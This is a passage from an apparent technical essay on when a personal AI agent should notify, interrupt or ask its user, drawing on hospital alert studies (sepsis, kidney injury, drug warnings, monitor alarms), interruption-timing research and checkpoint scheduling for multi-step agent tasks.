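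That 14 percent is the value of *p* after the detector has flagged a bill. If telling the user has the same drawbacks and benefits as asking about the appointment, *p* is below the 0.20 at which a message becomes worthwhile. Reducing false alarms would raise *p* far more than catching more errors would. Even if the detector caught all 100 errors, only 17 percent of its flags would be correct. With the original sensitivity, a specificity of 96.8 percent would bring *p* up to 0.20, and 99.2 percent would bring it to about 0.50.

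Frequent checking multiplies false alarms. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a demonstration of a desktop assistant that by default checks the user's activity every 15 seconds, or 240 times an hour. If each check had a specificity of 95 percent, the assistant would raise about 12 false alarms in an hour when nothing needed attention.

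But an alert with a low positive predictive value can still be worth sending. If the benefit of a true alert is 100 times the burden of reading one, the threshold c/b is 1 percent, and an alert that is right 14 percent of the time is well above it. This is the usual argument for medical alerts about deadly conditions. Hospitals have tested its two assumptions, that a true alert brings a large benefit and that a false one does no harm beyond the time it takes to dismiss.

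### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis should be a good case for alerting, since it kills quickly and early treatment saves lives. The best-known sepsis alert is the Epic Sepsis Model from Epic Systems, a maker of hospital records software. It updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it after its release in 2018.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, which means that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis would get a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. At the alert threshold in the study, the model flagged 18 percent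 of all hospitalizations but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases.

By these figures, about 12 percent of the flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis, but in most of those cases doctors had given timely antibiotics. Only 183 of the 6,971 flagged hospitalizations, or one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis who did not get timely antibiotics. For deciding whether to interrupt a doctor, one in 38 is a better estimate of *p* than 12 percent, because an alert adds little when the patient is already getting the right treatment.

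The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors were already worried. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), the model's accuracy fell from 87 percent to 63 percent on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 percent on data from before they ordered a blood culture. At one major health system, staff acknowledged only 13 percent of the model's alerts in 2023.

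Johns Hopkins University's Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) has a better reputation, largely because of a five-hospital study published in 2022. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports that the study covered 6,877 patients with sepsis. After adjustment, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients for whom a clinician confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1).

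The studies of Epic's alert and TREWS measured different things, so together they don't establish that Epic's alert failed and TREWS saved lives. The Michigan study measured how well the scores predicted sepsis, not whether the alerts changed patients' outcomes. The TREWS study compared patients whose alerts got a quick response with those whose alerts did not, but according to the review, nobody randomized the responses. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts faster on well-staffed wards or when a patient's symptoms made the diagnosis easy. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* credits much of the difference to involving nurses and intensive care doctors in the design of TREWS. That is plausible, but the systems also differed in their training data, what they predicted and how much support they had from their hospitals.

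Epic released a clearly better second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own patients. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours.

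Two of the sites show how the rarity of a condition affects the share of alerts that are correct. The model was best at separating patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where its area under the curve was 0.92, compared with 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University. But only 20 percent of the patients it flagged in Cleveland had sepsis, compared with 26 percent in Oregon, because sepsis was much less common in Cleveland. It occurred in 1.8 percent of the encounters analysed there and 6.4 percent of those in Oregon.

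The threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases also varied, from 14 at one site to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get far too many alerts or far too few. A personal agent that ships with one threshold for everybody could have the same problem, since a score that signals trouble for a user with regular bills may be normal for a freelancer.

Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure the effect on deaths, and few others have. The 2025 review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts in emergency care reported clinical outcomes. In one of the three, a randomized trial in Thailand, 68 percent of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour with the alert, compared with about 60 percent without it.

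SCREEN, which Arabi and colleagues published in 2025, is the largest randomized test of an alert's effect on deaths. It used a simple rule instead of a learned model. An alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state) within 12 hours, and it came with a set procedure for responding. Wards in five Saudi hospitals switched from silent to visible alerts in a random order. According to a summary by Critical Care Reviews, the trial covered 60,055 ward admissions, and 3.2 percent of patients died in hospital within 90 days with visible alerts, compared with 3.1 percent with silent ones. After statistical adjustment, the risk of death was 15 percent lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7 to 23 percent).

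The adjustment is reasonable because every ward moved from silent to visible alerts, so the visible period came later, during the COVID-19 pandemic. At admission, 11.8 percent of patients in the visible-alert group had COVID-19, against 5.2 percent in the silent-alert group. But the whole benefit depends on how well the statistical model accounts for such changes. Doctors and nurses did respond to the alerts. Among patients who triggered one, 14.4 percent got intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, and 6.8 percent when they could not. Some harms were more common with visible alerts, including new dialysis and infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic treatment. Others were less common, including new infections with drug-resistant bacteria.

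SCREEN is the best evidence so far that an alert about a rare emergency can save lives. It also suggests that a false alert can do more than waste a few seconds, because staff act on alerts, and fluids and antibiotics can harm a patient who doesn't need them.

### Kidney alerts and the need for something useful to do

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It causes no symptoms at first and doctors often overlook it, but software can easily detect it from a routine blood test. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested whether telling doctors about it helps. They randomized 6,030 patients in six American hospitals to an alert or to usual care. The alert popped up when a clinician opened the patient's record, and let the clinician add the condition to the problem list and order tests.

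The team had decided beforehand that this kind of interruption would be worth adding if it cut bad outcomes by a fifth, but it did not reduce them. Within 14 days, 21.3 percent of patients in the alert group had died, started dialysis or got worse, compared with 20.9 percent under usual care.

The results were worse in the two non-teaching hospitals, where 15.6 percent of patients with alerts died (59 deaths), compared with 8.6 percent of those without (33 deaths). The researchers had planned from early on to look for differences between hospitals, but they grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results, so chance may explain some or all of the difference. Nobody knows how the alert could have caused the deaths. Across the trial, patients in the alert group got somewhat more intravenous fluid, but Wilson and colleagues did not find that changes in care explained the outcomes.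 Wilson told Medical Xpress, in *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021), that too much fluid and distraction were possible causes, but there was no "one clear culprit". The ethics boards had waived patients' consent partly because an alert seemed unlikely to affect anyone's welfare.

These alerts were mostly true, so false alarms cannot be the main reason they failed to help. A more likely reason is that doctors have no proven treatment for acute kidney injury in general, according to the trial report. Doctors learned of a problem from the alert but had to work out what to do about it. In terms of the model, *p* was high and *b* was close to zero.

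Later studies mostly fit this explanation. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert combined with a bundle of recommended care in a trial of 2,208 patients. Doctors diagnosed and treated the condition more often, but patients did no better. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths. Patients with alerts were less likely to get worse but more likely to receive dialysis.

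A more specific alert had somewhat better results. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested one that appeared only when a patient with kidney injury was taking a drug that could make it worse. The Hospitalist (2022) reported that doctors stopped the drugs significantly more often, and that one subgroup of patients had better outcomes. The subgroup result is weak evidence that the alert improved patients' health. The change in prescribing is easier to believe, because the alert pointed to a particular decision that the doctor could make immediately.

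A true alert helps only if the recipient doesn't already know about the problem and wouldn't find out in time, can do something about it, and does something that works. The more often any of these conditions fails, the lower *b* is. Suppose a true warning about a bill is worth $10 if the user needed it and acts on it. If the user would have noticed the problem half the time anyway, and acts on only half of the remaining warnings, the average benefit falls to $2.50. With a reading cost of $2, the agent should then send the warning only if *p* is above 0.80, up from 0.20 at a benefit of $10.

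Before building an alert, the designer can write down what the user should do on receiving it. "Your electricity bill is unusually high" leaves the user to investigate, while "The supplier estimated your meter reading this quarter; send a photo of the meter by Thursday and they will correct the bill" gives them a task that takes a minute. If the designer can't name a useful action, the event probably belongs in the log or the digest. A smartwatch reading with no clear next step has the same problem and may also frighten the user.

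### How agents estimate these quantities

Current research on proactive agents concentrates on *p*. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to estimate whether each event in a user's computer activity, such as a file edit or website visit, calls for help. When the estimate reaches 0.5, a large language model writes a suggestion. On a benchmark for desktop assistants, this improved the suggestions of all 14 language models they tried. With Qwen3-8B, the share of suggestions that were right rose from 15 to 57 percent, while the share of opportunities it caught fell only from 99 to 97 percent. The small model takes about 11 milliseconds per event, so an agent can run it all the time.

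The threshold of 0.5 is the same for every event, whether a mistake would be trivial or serious. In Horvitz's terms, it is right for a suggestion only if the burden of reading one is half the benefit of a good one. The training objective has no term for harm or interruption. The output also may not be a true probability, because the training gives less weight to events that call for help, which shifts the estimates. Such events were the majority in the training data but are a small minority in a real day of mail and bills, so an agent at home would probably be right less than 57 percent of the time.

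Another weakness is the benchmark's labels, which come from suggested tasks and recorded acceptances. An automated judge scores the results. The labels can show whether a suggestion looks helpful, but not whether a user would be glad an hour later to have been interrupted.

There is less research on the other quantities. Bui and Evangelopoulos suggest using signs such as idle time, typing rhythm, the calendar and how often a programmer has recently dismissed messages to estimate how much an interruption would disrupt them, but they present no measurements. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each. They had nothing else to do, so this figure excludes the disruption to other work.

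Harm is probably the hardest to estimate from data, because serious mistakes are rare and the user may never connect them with the agent. Ratios are more useful here than dollar values. Asking a user "How many unnecessary questions would you accept to prevent one wrongly moved appointment?" gives a direct estimate of h/c. An answer of 50 puts the threshold for acting at 0.98.

An agent can also learn *p* from the user's behaviour. LookOut counted an email as relevant if the user opened the calendar soon after reading it, so it could also learn from emails on which it had stayed silent. Learning from approvals is riskier. Suppose the user wants 90 percent of the actions the agent proposes and approves all of those, but refuses only 13.6 percent of the rest. The user approves 98.6 percent of all requests. An agent that treats every approval as proof that the user wanted the action will estimate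 *p* at above 0.98 and stop asking, although at the true probability of 0.90 acting without asking loses the user money.

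## Choosing the moment to interrupt

The cost of answering a question depends on when the agent asks, although the previous section treated it as a fixed $2. A question about a bill takes a few seconds to answer on the bus, but it can make the user lose their place in the middle of a presentation. Once the agent has decided that a message is worth sending, it can often make the interruption less disruptive by waiting for a better moment, as long as the delay does no harm.

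### What interruptions cost

Westbrook and colleagues (2010), in *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors*, observed 98 nurses preparing and giving 4,271 medications in two Sydney hospitals. The nurses were interrupted in 53 percent of cases. At least one clinical error, such as a wrong dose, occurred in 25 percent of administrations without interruptions and 39 percent of those with three. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3 percent without interruptions and 4.7 percent with four. Experienced nurses were no less likely to make clinical errors than new ones.

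These figures come from ordinary shifts, where interruptions were not randomly assigned. Complicated prescriptions take longer to prepare, leaving more time for both interruptions and errors, and a chaotic ward also produces more of both. The link did not depend on the hospital or the nurse's characteristics, but that doesn't rule out these explanations. The sample included only about 175 administrations with three interruptions. A quarter of the administrations without interruptions also went wrong, so interruptions can explain only part of the problem.

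A laboratory study gives better evidence of cause, because the researchers controlled the interruptions. *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* found that significantly more nurses in a simulated chemotherapy clinic made errors when interrupted. The team then worked with users to design measures against these errors. With these in place, the number of interrupted nurses who made a mistake fell from 16 of 18 to 11 of 19 when checking the volume in a syringe, and from 17 of 18 to 11 of 19 when programming a pump. More than half of the nurses still made each mistake, so such measures only partly substitute for not interrupting people.

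Preventing interruptions on a real ward is difficult too. In *Effectiveness of a 'do not interrupt' vest intervention to reduce medication errors*, Berdot, Vilfaillot and colleagues (2021) randomized 29 units in four French hospitals. In some units, nurses wore a vest to signal that they should not be interrupted while preparing medication, and a poster at the entrance explained why. Nurses wore the vest for 90 percent of the observed doses, but the error rate was 7.1 percent in the vest group and 6.2 percent in the control group, a difference that chance could explain. Interruptions affected 15 percent of doses in the vest group and 21 percent in the control group, but Berdot and colleagues concluded that the vest had no effect on interruptions either.

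The vest did not clearly reduce interruptions, so the trial can't show whether fewer interruptions would lead to fewer errors. But the trial found no association between interruptions and errors, which somewhat weakens the evidence from Sydney. A vest works only if other people heed it, whereas a background agent can hold back its own messages.

### Four ways to deliver a message

*Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) tested four ways for software to interrupt someone. The table lists each with a suitable message from the running example.

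| Method | How it works | Suitable message |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The message appears at once and the user has to deal with it. | An earlier clinic appointment has come free, and other patients can take it. |
| Negotiated | The software signals that it has something, and the user decides when to open it. | A draft reply to a friend is ready to read. |
| Mediated | A program judges how busy the user is and picks the moment. | The clinic has moved tomorrow's appointment. |
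| Scheduled | Messages wait for a fixed time. | The water company has announced new prices. |

The 36 participants played a video game in which they steered stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building. Each jumper had to bounce three times to reach safety, and the game could not be paused. Each four-and-a-half-minute round also included 80 small puzzles about matching shapes or colors. In the immediate version, each puzzle covered the game as soon as it came up. In the negotiated version, each puzzle flashed for 150 milliseconds, and the player chose when to open it. The mediated version usually held puzzles back until few jumpers were on the screen, and the scheduled version released them every 25 seconds.

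Players saved fewer jumpers under all four methods than when they played without puzzles. They did best at the game when they could negotiate, but they left more puzzles unfinished and took longer to get to them. With immediate delivery, they did the puzzles promptly but made more mistakes on them. McFarlane recommends negotiation in general, and immediate delivery where small differences in timeliness are critical.

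For a personal agent, that advice suits messages that can safely go unread for a while. A badge on the agent's icon lets the user finish a paragraph first, but the user may not open it until the clinic has closed. Of the 36 people, 17 liked negotiation best and five ranked it last, so the user should be able to choose the method for ordinary messages.

The experiment is a poorer guide to the scheduled method, which produced the worst results in the game. Players were interrupted every 25 seconds and had to clear all the waiting puzzles while jumpers kept falling out of sight. A daily digest read over breakfast interrupts far less often and doesn't compete with an urgent task. The mediated method measured workload crudely, by the number of jumpers on the screen, so an agent with access to the user's calendar might choose better moments.

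### Holding a message until the user is free

Bounded deferral is a mediated method with a time limit. If the user is busy when a message arrives, the agent holds it until they reach a natural break, such as the end of a meeting. If no break comes before the limit, the agent delivers the message anyway. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, work out how long the limit should be from three quantities:

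- *f(t)*, the loss to the user from getting the message *t* minutes late
- *c*, the cost of interrupting the user while they are busy, compared with reaching them when they are free
- *g(t)*, the probability that the user is still busy after *t* minutes

If the agent sets the limit at *t*, the expected cost is

W(t) = [c + f(t)] × g(t) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s) × [−g′(s)] ds

The first term covers a user who is still busy at the limit and so suffers the interruption and the full delay. The integral covers a user who becomes free earlier, at some time *s*, and suffers only the delay up to then.

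If the user has the same chance, λ, of becoming free in any given minute, waiting another minute has a chance λ of avoiding the interruption. It therefore prevents λc of harm on average, where c is the harm done by an interruption. **The agent should hold the message while another minute of delay does less harm than λc, and deliver it when the delay starts to do more.** If delay never becomes that harmful, the agent should wait until the user is free. If delay is very harmful at first and less so later, the agent has to compare the total harm of interrupting now with that of waiting.

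Suppose the user is in a meeting, interrupting them costs $2 more than reaching them afterwards, and they have a 5 percent chance of becoming free in any minute. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the delay costs less than 10 cents a minute, which is 5 percent of $2.

The clinic has offered an earlier appointment to several patients, and there is a 5 percent chance each minute that another patient takes it. With the previous section's benefit of $10 and a probability of 0.50 that the user wants the slot, the first minute of delay costs about 25 cents. If the agent waits for the meeting to end, there is an even chance that the slot will be gone, so the average loss is $2.50. That is more than the $2 cost of interrupting, so the agent should ask at once.

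A clinic moves the user's appointment tomorrow from 3 p.m. to 9 a.m. while the user is in a meeting. If the user can't come at 9, they need to phone before the clinic closes at 5 p.m. Delay does almost no harm until late afternoon, when the risk of missing that deadline rises quickly. The agent should tell the user as soon as the meeting ends, or at 4:30 p.m. if it is still going, to leave time for a call.

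An agent handling a user's bills finds that the electricity bill is double the usual amount and due on Friday. The user may need to contact the supplier before paying, so the agent sets noon on Thursday as the latest time to ask. Until then, it can wait for a quiet moment or put the question in the evening digest.

How long the agent can wait before interrupting depends on the date by which the user has to act, which may be well before the date in the message. A later section covers what the agent should do if nobody answers.

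#### How long people stay busy

*Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005) estimated how long messages would wait if they were held until the user was no longer busy. It used logs from 113 people at Microsoft who had written their own rules for when they counted as busy, based on what they were doing on the computer and whether someone was talking nearby. Over three working days, the system recorded 4,803 busy spells with a mean length of 43 seconds. A message arriving at a random moment in a busy spell would wait about 53 seconds on average, longer than the mean spell, because spell lengths varied widely and more messages arrive during long spells than short ones.

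Horvitz and colleagues also matched a week of two employees' email to the times they were busy. Delaying alerts by up to four minutes would have cut the alerts that reached one employee while busy from 20 to 4, and those that reached the other from 80 to none. These figures come from replaying the logs, so they don't show whether either person would have worked better or felt calmer.

Spells of 43 seconds also suggest that the rules picked up brief changes of activity. A programmer who stops typing to look at another window may count as free while still concentrating on the problem. The user of a personal agent will often be busy for much longer, such as when driving, sleeping or sitting in a meeting. A four-minute limit would then only delay the interruption. For these longer spells, the calendar and the time of day are probably better guides than a fixed chance per minute, since the agent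 can see when a meeting is due to end.

A message can also arrive too early. A reminder about an insurance renewal six weeks away is easy to dismiss and forget. In *Time and Space*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose a "decision window", a set period before a deadline in which a personal agent may send a reminder if the matter is still open and the expected value of acting outweighs the disruption. They have not built or tested this part of their system, and they leave open how to measure either quantity. But the idea fits well with bounded deferral, because the window sets the earliest sensible time for a message, the deferral limit sets the latest, and the agent can look for a break between those times.

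### Digests and complete silence

The agent can deliver messages with no urgent deadline at set times, without judging how busy the user is. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz et al., 2019) describes a two-week field experiment that tested this approach with phone notifications. Participants were randomly assigned to get notifications as usual, in hourly batches, in three batches a day, or not at all.

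People who received their notifications in three batches a day reported feeling more attentive, more productive, in a better mood and more in control of their phones than people who received them as usual. Hourly batches brought little of this benefit. Turning notifications off entirely did not help much either, and participants in that group reported more anxiety and fear of missing out.

The outcomes were self-reported, and participants knew how their phones were behaving, so expectations may account for some of the improvement. Two weeks is also a short time to get used to silence. Still, the result is a reason not to treat silence as the safest setting for an agent. Someone who hears nothing can't tell whether nothing has happened or something has gone wrong, and may keep checking. A digest that arrives on time even on quiet days lets them tell the difference. It works best if the user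 also knows which kinds of messages the agent will send immediately.

### Where to put checks in a long task

In a task with many steps, such as comparing insurers and filling in an application, the agent has to decide how far to go before showing the user its work. An early mistake may spoil everything after it if the agent waits until the end, but asking after every step may save the user little or no effort.

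People who use agents at work already find waiting for them awkward. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 employees of a large technology company who used agents daily. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, although this felt like wasted time. Eleven described switching to other work, which often absorbed them for longer than they had intended. One said a run might take "five seconds, or like an hour". Participants wanted help during these waits to be easy to ignore and to start only when they chose, without pop-ups. An agent that schedules its checks in advance could at least tell users roughly when it will need them.

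#### The checking cycle

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise existing agents on tasks such as booking a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most followed the same cycle:

1. **Confirm:** look at the result and decide whether it is right.
2. **Diagnose:** if it is wrong, go through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake.
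3. **Correct:** tell the agent what to do instead.
4. **Redo:** wait while the agent repeats the work from that step onward.

Zhou and colleagues turned this cycle into a model that picks the checkpoints with the lowest expected time. A mistake at one step makes every later result wrong until someone corrects it. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. Let V(i) be the expected time from step *i* to the end of the task under the best schedule, and let *m* be the step with the first mistake. The expected time is then

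T(i, j) = confirm + P(no mistake) × V(j) + Σ P(first mistake at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step from *i* + 1 to *j*. If the user finds no mistake, they carry on from step *j*. If they find one at step *m*, they inspect steps *i* + 1 to *m*, correct the mistake and wait while the agent redoes steps *m* to *j*. The last verified step is then *m* − 1, so the remaining time is V(m − 1). V(i) is the smallest T(i, j) over all later *j*, and a program can find it by starting at the last step and working backwards.

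#### A task with five steps

In the paper's example, the agent gets the five steps right with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Correction time can be left out because the user has to correct mistakes under any schedule.

The calculation starts with a user who has verified step 4, and whose only option is to check after step 5. This takes one unit. With probability 0.15 the step is wrong, and the user spends one unit on inspecting it and one on the redo before being back where they started. So V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × [2 + V(4)], which gives 1.53 units. The same method, applied to earlier steps, gives these totals for four schedules:

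| Checks after steps | Chance that the first check finds no mistake | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 32% | 9.7 units |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 70% | 9.0 units |
| 1, 2, 3 and 5 | 70% | 8.3 units |
| 2 and 5 | 49% | 7.5 units |

A single check at the end is the slowest of these. The run is fully correct only 32 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.85), and otherwise the user may have to search all five steps. Zhou and colleagues report that the best schedule has checks after steps 1, 2, 3 and 5, but solving their published equation with these numbers gives only two checks, after steps 2 and 5. Either way, the user should check soon after the two risky first steps and can skip the check after step 4.

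The best spacing between checks depends on the agent and the task. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the best spacing was wider when confirming took longer or when finding or redoing a mistake was quicker. In a task with 16 steps, an agent that got each step right 70 percent of the time or less needed a check after nearly every step, while an agent that got each step right 99 percent of the time needed only one check, at the end.

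#### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's schedule of intermediate checks with a single check at the end. The 48 participants supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Intermediate checks cut the average task time from 265 seconds to 229, a reduction of 13.54 percent. Of the participants, 39 (81 percent) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred the single check.

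Nearly all the benefit came from catching early mistakes. Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29 percent when the agent went wrong near the beginning and by about 2 percent when it went wrong in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 percent when the mistake came late. Each check was also 38 percent quicker on average because participants had fewer steps to think about.

The 13.54 percent saving applies to tasks in which the agent makes a mistake. Every pair of runs in the comparison contained a mistake, and each participant saw only one run without any. Intermediate checks can only add time to a run without mistakes. The study set the agent's accuracy at 87.5 to 93 percent per step, so about two thirds of tasks would contain a mistake. Current agents do much better on many everyday tasks, so the average saving would be smaller and the best schedule would have fewer checks.

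Participants also sat and waited while the agent worked, which took 78 percent of the total time. The user of a background agent is doing something else, so they lose little time when the agent redoes a few steps, but each check interrupts them. In terms of time alone, both differences favor fewer checks.

Time is the wrong measure for irreversible steps, though. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions add mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. To move a clinic appointment, for example, our agent looks up the free slots, compares them with the calendar, picks one, books it and cancels the old one. The natural place for a check is just before the booking, when the user can see the choice and there is nothing to undo. The agent can prepare everything while the user is busy and hold the question until they are free or the slot is at risk.

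The model also depends on users recognizing a mistake when they see one. Even in the first, small study, participants failed to identify an existing mistake in 5 of 40 trials. Some couldn't say whether a slightly more expensive hotel in a better location was wrong. In Yan's experiment, even people who reviewed every action often approved overreach. When users miss a mistake, an intermediate check can make matters worse, because in the model everything before a passed check counts as correct. If the user approves a wrong date at step 2 and notices a problem at step 5, the search for its cause starts at step 3.

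## Keeping the number of alerts and questions low enough to be read

Even a well-timed message is useless if the user has stopped reading what the agent sends. Staff at many hospitals have stopped reading drug warnings, and the hospitals have tried several remedies.

### How often clinicians override warnings

Clinicians override 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts, according to a commonly quoted figure from a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues (cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a later review of 23 studies, found almost the same range, 46 to 96 percent.

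Several newer figures are near or above the top of that range. In 2023, prescribers at an Alabama hospital overrode 98.9 percent of 101,492 drug allergy alerts (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*). Even when alerts were classed as "very severe", prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88 percent of 38,409 of them (*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*). Pharmacists who reviewed overrides there recommended a change in only 3.2 percent of cases.

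### Bad alerts or careless people

That last figure suggests many of the warnings were not worth heeding. Poly and colleagues also collected expert judgments of whether overrides were appropriate, and the results vary widely, even for one type of alert.

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
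| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Drug risky in old age | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Each research team wrote its own criteria, so some of the variation comes from the reviewers. But rates also differ widely by type of alert within a single hospital. At one teaching hospital in the review, 98 percent of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate, compared with 62 percent for drug-interaction alerts. In a study of intensive care units, clinicians overrode 88.5 percent of alerts overall, and more than four fifths of the overrides were appropriate for allergy, interaction and kidney-function alerts. They overrode only 2.3 percent of alerts about drugs that are risky in old age, but most of those overrides were inappropriate. Masud and colleagues cite a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from the drug when an override is inappropriate.

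Doctors can be right to ignore most alerts and still miss the important ones. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed 382 alerts from a Korean emergency department and judged only 28 (7.3 percent) relevant to the patient. The doctors responded appropriately to 92.4 percent of the alerts, mostly by ignoring irrelevant ones, but they also ignored 15 of the 28 relevant ones. The sample came from the 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so alerts in general are probably relevant more often. The alerts also appeared beside the order without requiring a click, so some doctors may never have read them.

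The Alabama data suggest that clinicians who override nearly every alert stop distinguishing serious alerts from the rest. They overrode 98.5 percent of the alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9 percent of the others. Physicians there told Masud and colleagues informally that they often knew when a false alert was coming and picked a meaningless reason to get past it.

A high override rate is therefore a reason to examine the alerts before blaming the people who receive them, but it doesn't show that the alerts are useless. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that doctors overrode 78 percent of alerts about drugs and kidney function, a moderate rate by hospital standards. Reviewers judged only 29 percent of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. A hospital that deleted its most frequently overridden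 alerts could easily delete useful ones.

### Overload or habit

If people respond less to alerts over time, the cause could be cognitive overload or desensitization. In cognitive overload, people receive so many uninformative alerts that they lack the time or concentration to pick out the ones that matter, so the remedy is to send fewer uninformative alerts. In desensitization, people respond well to a new alert and then get used to it, so the remedy is to retire old alerts or change how they look.

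Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians at health centers in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, they received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, which the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. If overload was the cause, clinicians with more work, sicker patients, more reminders per visit or more repeats should have accepted a smaller share of reminders. If desensitization was the cause, acceptance of a newly introduced reminder should have started high and then fallen.

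The typical clinician accepted 19 percent of reminders. After adjustment for other differences, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30 percent lower acceptance rate (95% confidence interval 18 to 40 percent), and each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats with a 10 percent lower rate (5 to 14 percent). These are relative changes, so with one more reminder per visit, a 20 percent acceptance rate would fall to 14 percent. The number of visits a clinician handled made no difference.

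If the 30 percent figure described the effect of giving a clinician more reminders, the number accepted per visit would peak at three reminders. Two reminders would produce 1.4 times as many acceptances as one, three would produce 1.47 times as many, and four only 1.37 times as many, because the fourth would reduce acceptances of the other three by more than it added.

The study can't establish that, because it compared clinicians with one another without changing anyone's reminders. Patients who trigger many reminders also tend to be complicated, and the adjustment may not fully account for that. Ignoring reminders may also be part of the reason some clinicians see more repeats, since an ignored reminder may come back at the next visit. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode its repeats 88 percent of the time.

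Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitization, but they examined only six new reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for just one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Desensitization may still occur with some alerts, since an earlier study they cite found that the response rate to clinical trial recruitment alerts fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

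Overload also occurs outside the software used during a doctor's visit, including in channels much like those a personal agent uses. Ancker and colleagues cite a trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text, in which each additional message per week was associated with 41 percent lower odds of recalling a message's content.

### Alarms at the bedside

Monitors in intensive care units produce far more alarms than prescribing software. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm in five units, with 77 beds in total, over 31 days. The monitors produced 2.56 million alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Specially trained nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms about abnormal heart rhythms and found that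 88.8 percent were false.

Some true alarms were no more useful than the false ones. Of 168 that correctly identified ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly heart rhythm, 93 percent were for episodes too short to need treatment. The monitors also kept sounding for patients with persistent atrial fibrillation, which the staff already knew about.

Staff can miss the rare alarm that matters. Drew and colleagues describe a death, publicized in 2010, in which a patient's monitor sounded repeatedly for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit recalled hearing the alarm. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

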